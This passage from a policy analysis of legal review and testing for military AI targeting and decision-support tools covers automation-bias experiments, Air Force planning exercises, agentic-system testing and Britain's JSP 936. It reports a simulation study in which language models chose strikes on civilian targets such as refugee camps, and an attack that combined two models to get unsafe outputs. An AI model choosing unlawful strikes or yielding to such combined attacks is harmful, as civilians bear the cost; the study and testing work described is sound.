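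A state could disclose its review procedure without disclosing the results. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practices on reviews and testing. For decision support, it would help even if each state only announced whether it considers target recommenders subject to review.

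### Whether wider review would overwhelm the lawyers

Armed forces use AI for maintenance, budgeting, intelligence and much else, and many have few lawyers who can assess it. Requiring those lawyers to review every DSS could delay useful software, including tools that protect civilians. Worse, an overloaded reviewer may approve systems without reading the file, just as a hurried analyst may approve a system's output without checking it.

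Screening AI tools before giving them a full review can save reviewers much of their time. Suppose, as a plausible example, that a force has 200 tools and five reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year, for a total of 7,500 hours. If a full review takes 150 hours, reviewing every tool would take the team 30,000 hours, or four years. If the team first spends two hours checking whether each tool could influence an attack, and finds 20 that could, the screening takes 400 hours and the full reviews take 3,000, leaving 4,100 hours in the year.

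Updates could easily use up those hours. If each of the 20 tools changes every month and the lawyers spend 20 hours on every change, they need another 4,800 hours a year. If they review only the changes that meet a trigger, and one in four does, they need 1,200. The objection is therefore quite strong against continuous legal review of every change, but much weaker against quick screening combined with specified triggers. It also assumes that the lawyers do all the work, although engineers can run most of the tests that show whether an update meets a trigger.

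Screening is only as reliable as the owner's description of what a tool is for. Targeting staff may later start using a classifier that the team exempted as mapping software. The force can easily guard against this by limiting accounts to the users named in the screening form, so that a request from a new group goes to the lawyers first. If the team still lacks the hours for 20 full reviews, the force can field fewer tools that need review or hire more reviewers, but it cannot skip reviews, because Article 36 makes no exception for a small legal office.

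## Experiments and tests of people and software working together

A legal reviewer can work out from a war plan that an analyst will have 12 minutes per target. To learn whether she can catch errors in that time, someone has to show her wrong recommendations and count how many she rejects. Few published studies of armed forces do this. Most measure how people respond to advice in a simple task, how good the software's plans are, or which options a language model selects without supervision.

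### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Horowitz and Kahn first ran the experiment in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in 2024. The 2026 paper compares the cadets with the 702 people in that earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

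Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice. Everyone did five practice rounds and then ten real ones.

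The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
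| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the civilians, a gap too large to put down to chance. But there were only two possible answers, so the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

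The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show military training made the difference. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians lived in nine countries and took part three years earlier, before chatbots became common. In the 2024 paper, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. A short introduction to AI might make users more trusting before it makes them more careful. But in the comparison with the cadets, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

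The last row of the table may exaggerate algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from software, which appears there to be far more common than automation bias. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. They defined following advice as changing one's answer, so a cadet who was right from the start may have counted as averse. They concede that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

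Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while civilians hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment. Responding this way is sensible if suppliers' claims about testing are reliable, but otherwise it leaves cadets open to being misled.

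The experiment also covers only one kind of automation bias, in which people accept bad advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act when the software gives no warning, as some staff apparently did with Maven before the Minab strike.

### The Air Force's planning exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and human teams drew up "courses of action", or plans for dealing with a military problem. The second exercise took place in Las Vegas that summer, with help from the Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance specialists (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*).

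In U.S. Air Force experiments, AI software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about equal accuracy, according to the service's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times as fast as human staff but that some of its plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with the enthusiasm of the service's press release a few days earlier.

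Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A person who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. In practice, a staff would look only at the few that the software ranked highest.

In the third exercise, people typically took about 19 minutes to create courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's courses of action were viable and valid, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the exercises, said it had observed no hallucinations, meaning plausible but false outputs (Breaking Defense, 2026). Comparing the best program with typical human performance favours the software, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage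 points.

None of these figures measures legal judgement. A plan can be tactically valid and still cause excessive civilian harm. Ohlund said the factors the software considered included risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. "Risk" might include the risk to civilians, but a planner would need a separate score to know. The figures also compare software with people, so they don't show how well a staff using the software would spot the 3 in 100 plans that were invalid.

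### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tried to measure legal risk, but only in language models. He tested three publicly available models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, in 90 simulated air conflicts. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. The scenarios differed only in location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

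On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power plant, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
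| Simulations with at least one such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Six countries each taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. This is still serious, because deliberately bombing a refugee camp is unlawful however rarely it happens. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes is statistically clear, but GPT-4o's figure could differ from either by chance. Location made little difference to civilian strikes.

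Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on the average of three historical attacks. These values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Expected deaths per strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that a short test could miss behaviour that appears later in a crisis. This measure is not a test of proportionality, because he did not measure the military advantage of each strike, and many attacks on bridges are lawful.

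Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which he acknowledges may have encouraged the models to attack. The list also identified each target, so the test measured whether a model would choose to attack a refugee camp, not whether it would recognise one in a satellite image. There was no human comparison group. Companies have since released newer models, and armed forces may use specially adapted versions, so the rankings are of little use to a buyer today. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with the model they intend to field.

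Even a perfect test of the model would not predict what a staff using it will do, because people filter its output and catch some errors more easily than others. Any officer would notice a recommendation to bomb a hospital, but she might well approve a strike on a "naval facility" that has become a school. Suppose an old model makes ten errors in 100 recommendations, nine of them so obvious that the staff reject them. A new model makes only four errors, but all four are plausible and the staff catch just one. The new model is more accurate, yet the staff approve three wrong recommendations instead of one.

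Civilian research also supports testing people and software together. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in reviews of many studies, people usually do better with AI than without it, but the two together rarely beat whichever is better alone. A human approval step can therefore add errors as well as catch them.

### Testing software that works in many steps

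Agentic AI systems pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched "Agent Network", which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. Two months later, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can test such systems rigorously.

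Researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each practice, they worked out what testers assume about the system and whether agentic software would break that assumption. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and found that agentic software weakens all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | What goes wrong | Suggested response |
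|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can define the system's tasks, inputs and connections beforehand | The software finds its own inputs and can gain new tools after approval | Approve a narrow mission, examine every step as well as the final answer, and block certain actions automatically |
| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable, results stay valid and the goal stays fixed | The software accumulates memories, and small differences grow from step to step | Run each case many times to learn the normal variation, then watch for departures from it |
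| Composability | Parts that work separately will work together | Software agents pass mistakes to one another | Test the whole assembly and plant faults where one agent hands work to another |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It works too fast, or on too many things at once | Left for future research |

The stability problem could arise on a ship when an officer coming on watch inherits a map of nearby vessels from the software. The software has mixed sensor observations with its own inferences made during earlier watches, and she can't tell them apart. Nobody has changed the code, so no rule requires a new test. For composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

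Richard and colleagues recommend replacing broad assurances about a whole system with ten narrower claims that tests might support, such as that the system's results vary from run to run only within a stated range. Where no test can supply the evidence, they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and an expiry date for the approval. The proposals are reasonable, but they ran no experiments, and many of the methods they suggest are new and have never been tried in a military headquarters.

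The review leaves out supervisability for two reasons. Assessing it takes experiments with people, which were outside the practices reviewed, and nobody can judge whether a user trusts a system too much without first measuring the system's reliability. The omission is understandable, but it means the review offers no method for testing whether the user still makes the decisions.

### A test of whether the user still decides

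If a user is making the decision herself, a change in the legally important facts should change her decision even when the software's recommendation stays the same. Trainers can test this by giving two groups of officers the same recommendation to strike a warehouse, but including in one group's file a recent image of families sheltering inside. If both groups approve the strike equally often, the officers are following the recommendation. Trainers can also keep the facts constant and reverse the recommendation, to measure how much the recommendation alone affects officers' decisions.

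Trainers can test some legal judgement, although no instrument can measure whether harm is excessive. Before the test, the members of a panel of lawyers and commanders would each assess the cases independently, and trainers would keep only the cases on which the panel agreed. The test would cover only clear cases, but a staff that gets those wrong is unlikely to manage the difficult ones.

The main exercise should mix known errors among correct recommendations. The errors should include misidentified objects, correct identifications based on old evidence, lawful targets with too many civilians nearby, and files with a missing warning. The analysts, lawyers and commanders who will use the system should take part in their normal roles. For part of the exercise, they should record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, as at West Point. Separate runs with people alone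 and software alone would show what the combination adds.

About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the fielded system will be wrong one time in 20, trainers should plant errors at about that rate. Otherwise, they will probably overestimate how many errors their staff would catch.

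Trainers should then vary the time per case, the number of cases waiting and the display, including whether it shows one recommendation or several options. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of errors with ten minutes per case, 75 per cent with five and 30 per cent with one. Cutting the time from ten minutes to five would let only a few more errors through, but at one minute officers would miss most errors, so the force could set five minutes as the minimum.

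Three measures, starting with Wolf's detection rate, would cover most of what a planner needs:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wrong recommendations in which the user reports a problem, divided by all wrong recommendations | Too little time, evidence or training |
| Justified overrides | Wrong recommendations the user stops for a sound reason, divided by all wrong recommendations | If this is well below detection, users see errors but can't or daren't act on them |
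| Wrong overrides | Correct recommendations the user rejects, divided by all correct recommendations | Distrust, confusion or guessing |

Wrongly overriding the software can also do harm. An air defence crew that rejects a correct warning may lose its own unit. If a test ignored wrong overrides, a force could detect all of the software's errors simply by telling its officers to reject everything.

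### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing by itself

A force whose officers approve 95 per cent of recommendations might present this as evidence that the software is good, or that the officers are careful because they reject the other 5 per cent. Three units might each receive 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 200 | 190 | 190 |
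| Agreement with the software | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 of 190 | 10 of 190 | 1 of 190 |
| Decisions that were right | 95% | 90% | 99% |

Units B and C agreed with the software equally often, but B let every error through and C let through one. Unit A checked nothing and was still right 95 per cent of the time, because the software was right that often. A perfect unit would also have agreed with the software in 95 per cent of cases. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish excellent officers from useless ones unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong.

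Richard and colleagues describe how approval rates could mislead a headquarters in which software constantly proposes new tasks for units. The rates rise as the software improves, but also as officers get used to pressing "approve". The researchers suggest recording every rejection and the reason for it. That would help, but it wouldn't reveal errors that nobody noticed, so the exercise also needs planted errors.

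The test also needs enough planted errors. Unit C stopped nine out of ten, but with so few, its true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. If it stopped 90 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 82 to 95 per cent. If one recommendation in 20 contains a planted error, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 recommendations. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, or about one working day for each of 20 officers.

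Testing every combination of two time limits, two workloads and two displays would take eight times as long as testing one. Few commands could spare their staff for that. Commands could instead test only the conditions they expect and the worst ones they would accept.

### Students, staff and settings nobody tested

The cadets were about 22 years old and did a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. They did not face the pressures of a real operation, such as lethal consequences, a commander waiting for an answer or 20 hours without sleep. They also worked alone, whereas a targeting decision passes through several people who may each assume that someone else has checked. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and officers later in their careers. Experience could help these groups notice errors, or could make them more confident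 in a system that has usually been right.

More realistic exercises reduce the problem. The commander of the squadron that hosted the second DASH exercise said its conditions resembled real battle management, according to the Department of War. But participants who know an exercise contains planted errors will look harder for them. Trainers can partly avoid this by adding errors to routine exercises without saying when. They should never plant errors in a live operation, where a false target that nobody catches could lead to a real attack.

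Human Rights Watch argues that simulations and trials show only part of how AI systems fail, and objects to learning the rest by experimenting on the battlefield. A force can't test a system in every city, against every enemy and in every kind of weather beforehand, so some uncertainty will remain however much it spends.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Officers who miss most of the planted errors in a quiet room, with ten minutes per case, are unlikely to do better in a war, but those who catch nearly all of them under those conditions may still miss many in a war.

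## Assessing design, development and use as one life cycle

An exercise can show that officers need five minutes to catch most of a system's errors, but the software's developer can't guarantee that they will have that long. The armed force decides how many officers are on shift, how many targets it wants by morning and which rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may open fire) apply. It may also find a new use for the software a year later, as American forces did with Maven.

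A commander can add staff or slow the pace of an operation, but she can't make the system display an image's age or retrain a model that classifies civil defence workers as fighters. If she discovers during the operation that a function is missing, she can only work around the gap or stop using the system.

*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that meaningful human engagement is lost when roles change without a plan as software becomes more directive. It adds that deliberate design can reduce the loss. That design has to cover people's roles, which no supplier controls, as well as the software.

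### Nine stages or four

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, released *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle* (2024) as a 63-page white paper. It is a guide to the technical points that matter for meeting legal requirements, and to who is responsible for what, over a system's whole life. The framework divides that life into nine stages. Five activities continue throughout, as Assaad and Dorsey list them:

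- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
- transferring responsibility, accountability and knowledge
- considering the human, through training, education and the fit between people and system
- testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
- assessing risks.

The continuing activities are probably more useful to a planner than the stages, because many problems arise between stages. For example, Patriot's testers knew that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody passed this on to the operators during training.

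Assaad and Dorsey reduce the nine stages to four, which they say cover the same ground. They also shift the emphasis from human decisions to building the law into each stage. The last column below adds the people who usually make each decision.

| Stage | What Assaad and Dorsey put there | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Scope, objectives and legal obligations | The buyer and the future command choose the task, users and expected tempo; lawyers identify the duties |
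| Design | Requirements, architecture and interfaces, with outputs that people can explain and audit | Designers choose the model and screens; users and lawyers settle what each person has to see |
| Develop | Building and testing | Engineers build; testers measure the system with real users; the buyer accepts or rejects it |
| Deploy | Integration into operations, maintenance, and training in both the system and legal accountability | Commanders set staffing, tempo and permitted uses; engineers maintain the software |

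A four-stage life cycle is easier to remember, but its "deploy" stage has to cover first fielding, years of use, every update and each move to a new unit. Nearly everything that reportedly changed about Maven and Lavender changed during that stage. A planner who uses the four-stage version should at least assess first fielding and each later change of use separately.

### People who fit the system into a headquarters

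Developers and users can each make sensible decisions and still misunderstand one another. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue for recognising a third group, the integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and its way of making decisions. Integrators tell developers how the users work and teach users what the output means. Müller and colleagues complain that after a failure people usually blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators.

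In 1942, American codebreakers broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF was their codeword for Midway. Müller and colleagues use this example to argue that better integration would have taught users to vary their codewords. The example fits the theory a little too easily, since almost any failure of training could count as poor integration.

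They also rate the three groups in ten areas. Developers do badly in five, including understanding the system's overall purpose and responding when it fails. Users do badly in three, all concerning interpreting and using the output. Integrators do badly only in emergency response. These ratings come from the researchers' experience working with mathematicians and AI experts rather than from measurement, so they are a reasonable guess about where to look for gaps.

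Their subject is the decision to go to war. A state makes few such decisions, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Targeting staff, by contrast, make many decisions and can rehearse them, so a force can measure its errors. But both kinds of decision involve the same gap between developers and users. Before the Minab strike, an integrator could have learned by asking both sides that Palantir and some Centcom staff disagreed about whether Maven should flag old intelligence.

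Integrators also need enough standing to give bad news. Müller and colleagues point out that many integrators may be temporary contractors, who may keep quiet because a senior user can overrule or dismiss them. They recommend compulsory induction training, minimum standards for the role, and contracts that treat it as safety-critical work.

A small force that can't afford an integrator for each project could share one across several. Keeping the role separate from developers and users matters more than the job title, because a developer would be checking his own work and a user would be under pressure to meet her commander's deadline. For the same reason, the force, not the supplier, should employ integrators, and they should report to whoever approves fielding.

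### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain has made much of this compulsory policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies from the first idea to disposal and explicitly covers decision support, including software that develops courses of action. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

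The wide scope of JSP 936 is valuable because a decision support system may not undergo other checks. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) interpret Article 36 more narrowly than Buchan does, and think that software which only informs a commander may not need review under it. If they are right, JSP 936 could be the only formal assessment some targeting tools receive.

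Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from developers to an operational command, the outgoing RAISO must check that the new organisation has working lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. Large projects should also have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance.

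Every project's ethical risks must be assessed at the start, and again when its scope or outputs change materially. The risk rating determines who approves the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
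| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

The directive bases this rating on "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For a tool that proposes targets, the main safeguard is usually the person who checks its proposals. A team might rate the risk as critical without checks, then lower the rating to moderate by promising that analysts will check everything. The organisation could then approve its own project without anyone having measured how well the analysts catch errors. A team could avoid this by estimating residual risk from the share of errors that its analysts caught in an exercise.

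The division between "must" and "should" has a similar weakness. Teams must identify the users and involve them in development and testing, including tests of updates. But planning how many staff a system needs is only a "should", as is identifying other sources of information when AI advises an operator. An analyst without enough colleagues or another source can't check much of that advice.

The rule on halting is stricter. If severe harm is occurring, the organisation must stop development or use until it can manage the risk. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must take it out of service for review. The clause does not specify who gives these orders, so each project must name that person.

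The legal content is thinner than the ethical content. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the part that covers both. The legal paragraphs require a project team to take legal advice at the beginning, but they don't specify, for example, how certain an identification has to be before an attack. The ministry has since published a practitioner's handbook as Part 2, but its section on legal governance was still missing when Sari and Evans wrote.

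Most evidence of how the directive works in practice concerns appointments and advice. In May 2024, defence organisations were still nominating senior officers for AI ethics, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*. In 2025 the ministry said that every major organisation had appointed a RAISO, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Sari and Evans write that the Army's AI centre brings lawyers into its assurance work early. They say the Article 36 review team also tries to advise early, but that its capacity is stretched.

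These steps are useful, and the ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. But appointing an officer isn't evidence that the officer has ever changed a system. A list of projects that RAISOs had sent back, with the reasons, would be much better evidence.

### A target-nomination tool from plan to use

Suppose a brigade wants software that searches drone video and radio intercepts and nominates military vehicles for attack. The brigade expects up to 60 nominations an hour and has three analysts to check them. The assessment of this software could fit on one page that different people fill in as the project advances.

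| Stage | User | Application | Legal duty | Evidence | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Three analysts, a legal adviser, the commander | Military vehicles in open country by day; no people or buildings | Verification, proportionality, cancellation | Staffing table, expected nominations, time for a check | Senior official responsible for the purchase |
| Design | The same people, trying mock screens | Software blocks nominations outside the approved area | Facts each person needs for those duties | Trial of whether analysts can find an image's age and reject a nomination | The same official, on the integrator's advice |
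| Develop | Analysts from the brigade, at the planned workload | Tests in similar terrain and weather | Legal review of the tool with its procedures | Error rates by vehicle type; share of planted errors caught | Head of testing or legal reviewer |
| Deploy | Named account holders only | Each operation compared with the approved conditions | All duties in the attack | Logs, weekly samples, minutes spent on each check | Brigade commander, or a named safety officer outside the brigade |

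Before anyone writes code, the planners should calculate how much time analysts will have to check each nomination. Sixty nominations an hour, shared among three analysts, leave 20 for each, or three minutes per nomination. If a trial shows that a proper check takes ten minutes, one analyst can do only six an hour, so the brigade needs either ten analysts or a cap of 18 nominations an hour.

Even ten analysts may be too few. If one nomination in five requires another source, and getting it takes the analyst an extra 30 minutes, the average check takes 16 minutes. The brigade would then need 16 analysts, or a cap of 11. Keeping ten analysts on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires 30, before allowing for leave or illness.

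If the brigade ignores the calculation and its analysts still check properly, the queue grows by 42 nominations an hour. After five hours, 210 are waiting, and three analysts would need nearly 12 hours to clear them. Many of the vehicles would have moved by then, and the analysts would be under pressure to check faster. The designers should therefore build the cap into the software, and the page should name the one person who may raise it. The commander also has to decide which nominations fill the 18 places, because otherwise they will be filled according to the software's ranking.

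Sari and Evans raise a difficulty with this. They analyse a training card, developed with the ministry's science laboratory, about an imaginary system that recommends strikes quickly and frees several staff posts. A commander acts on one recommendation, and the strike causes excessive harm because the data on civilian movements were flawed. In their view, a commander has two lawful ways to use such a system. She can rely on its output if she has good reason to think it meets the legal standard and considers other information reasonably available to her. Otherwise, her staff must review the output themselves, which slows targeting to human speed and leads Sari and Evans to doubt that the system is worth having.

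I think they overstate that doubt. If the brigade's analysts used to find three vehicles an hour by hand, 18 properly checked nominations would still be six times as many. The posts the card frees up are more worrying, because a brigade needs those people for the checks.

### Returning findings to design and withdrawing approval

The approval should include a measurable error limit. Suppose it allows the brigade's tool to be wrong in at most 5 of every 100 nominations, and each week analysts from another unit check a random sample of 200. In the sixth week they find 24 errors, or 12 per cent, far more than chance would explain. In 18 of them, the tool mistook a tractor and trailer for a towed gun. The harvest has begun, and the developers trained the model on winter images.

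1. The commander suspends nominations of towed guns the same day. Her staff recheck any that they have approved but not yet attacked.
2. The integrator sends the developers the images, the conditions and the analysts' reasons for rejecting or accepting each one.
3. The developers and the integrator work out whether the cause lies in the model, the display or the way people use it.
4. Testers try the correction with the brigade's analysts, and the legal reviewer decides whether the approved conditions still hold.
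5. The official who approved fielding restores the approval, narrows it or withdraws it.

Suspending the tool only for towed guns may be enough. If 50 of the 200 nominations were towed guns, the other 150 contain six errors, or 4 per cent, which is within the limit. If the errors were spread across all types, the commander would have to switch off the whole tool. The suspension also needs a date on which the approval lapses unless someone renews it, or the brigade may gradually resume using the tool without a correction.

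Some findings can be addressed without new code. If the sample showed that analysts had passed the tractors after two minutes each, the brigade would have to lower the cap as well. If analysts had enough time but could not see the date of an image, they would need a different screen. Klonowska described this movement between use and redesign in The Hague. It depends on records of what people did as well as what the software produced.

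Commanders will switch off a system only if they can manage without it. A brigade that has cut its analysts, or let them forget how to develop targets by hand, would lose most of its ability to develop targets when the system's approval ended, so its commander would have a strong reason to keep a faulty tool running. JSP 936 calls it essential that training includes situations that force people back to earlier ways of working. A brigade could do this by switching the tool off for one day a month.

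### Delay, responsibility, paperwork and suppliers

All this takes time, and a force at war may not have much. Sari and Evans accept that asking technology companies to slow down for legal questions conflicts with the way start-ups work, but they argue that late assessment is worse. If lawyers find that a finished system can't be used lawfully, the ministry must pay for a redesign, restrict the system until it is of little use, or abandon it. The pressure to compromise on legal requirements grows with the money already spent.

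They give no figures for the time or money that early assessment saves, but Ding's evidence on late feedback also suggests that there are savings. When a need is urgent, a force can approve a very narrow use quickly and widen it as results arrive. The brigade could start with 18 nominations an hour, in one area, for one type of vehicle.

Another objection is that so many roles make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Each person who signs may assume that someone else has examined the difficult part, as several offices seem to have done before the Minab strike. Naming who may stop the project at each stage helps, but one official still has to be responsible for the final decision to field the system.

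The commander's legal position is clearer. Sari and Evans conclude that her duties in an attack would be no lighter if the software failed to display its uncertainties. She doesn't have to test the system herself and may rely on the work of testers, trainers and reviewers where appropriate. The completed assessment makes this reliance reasonable. This is still hard on a commander who inherits limits that other people chose, so she should be able to refuse a system without having to prove it unlawful.

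The most serious objection is that organisations may comply only on paper. British defence organisations must give the second permanent secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance every year, supported by evidence that others can audit. A statement that "a human approves every target" would be true of the brigade even if each check took only three minutes. An entry such as "ten minutes per check, measured weekly" is worth recording because it can be shown to be false, but someone outside the brigade has to compare it with the logs.

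Suppliers have information that a form cannot collect. According to Sari and Evans, the law of armed conflict does not oblige companies to design only systems that states can use lawfully. Private investors pay for much of the development, so a product may be nearly finished before a government lawyer sees it. Small firms rarely have lawyers who know this field. Sari and Evans put much of the blame on the government for not telling companies what performance its legal duties require.

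Assaad and Dorsey want states to demand proof of compliance before they buy. If a supplier still won't give full access to its product, under JSP 936 teams should find other ways to understand it well enough. They can do a good deal without the code, since they need only the working software to plant errors and time the analysts. But an exercise may not reveal that a supplier's training data labelled civil defence workers as fighters, particularly if the trainers use the same labels. A force that can't inspect such data could still use the product to find vehicles, because its analysts can check those against an image, but it should not use the product to decide who is a fighter.
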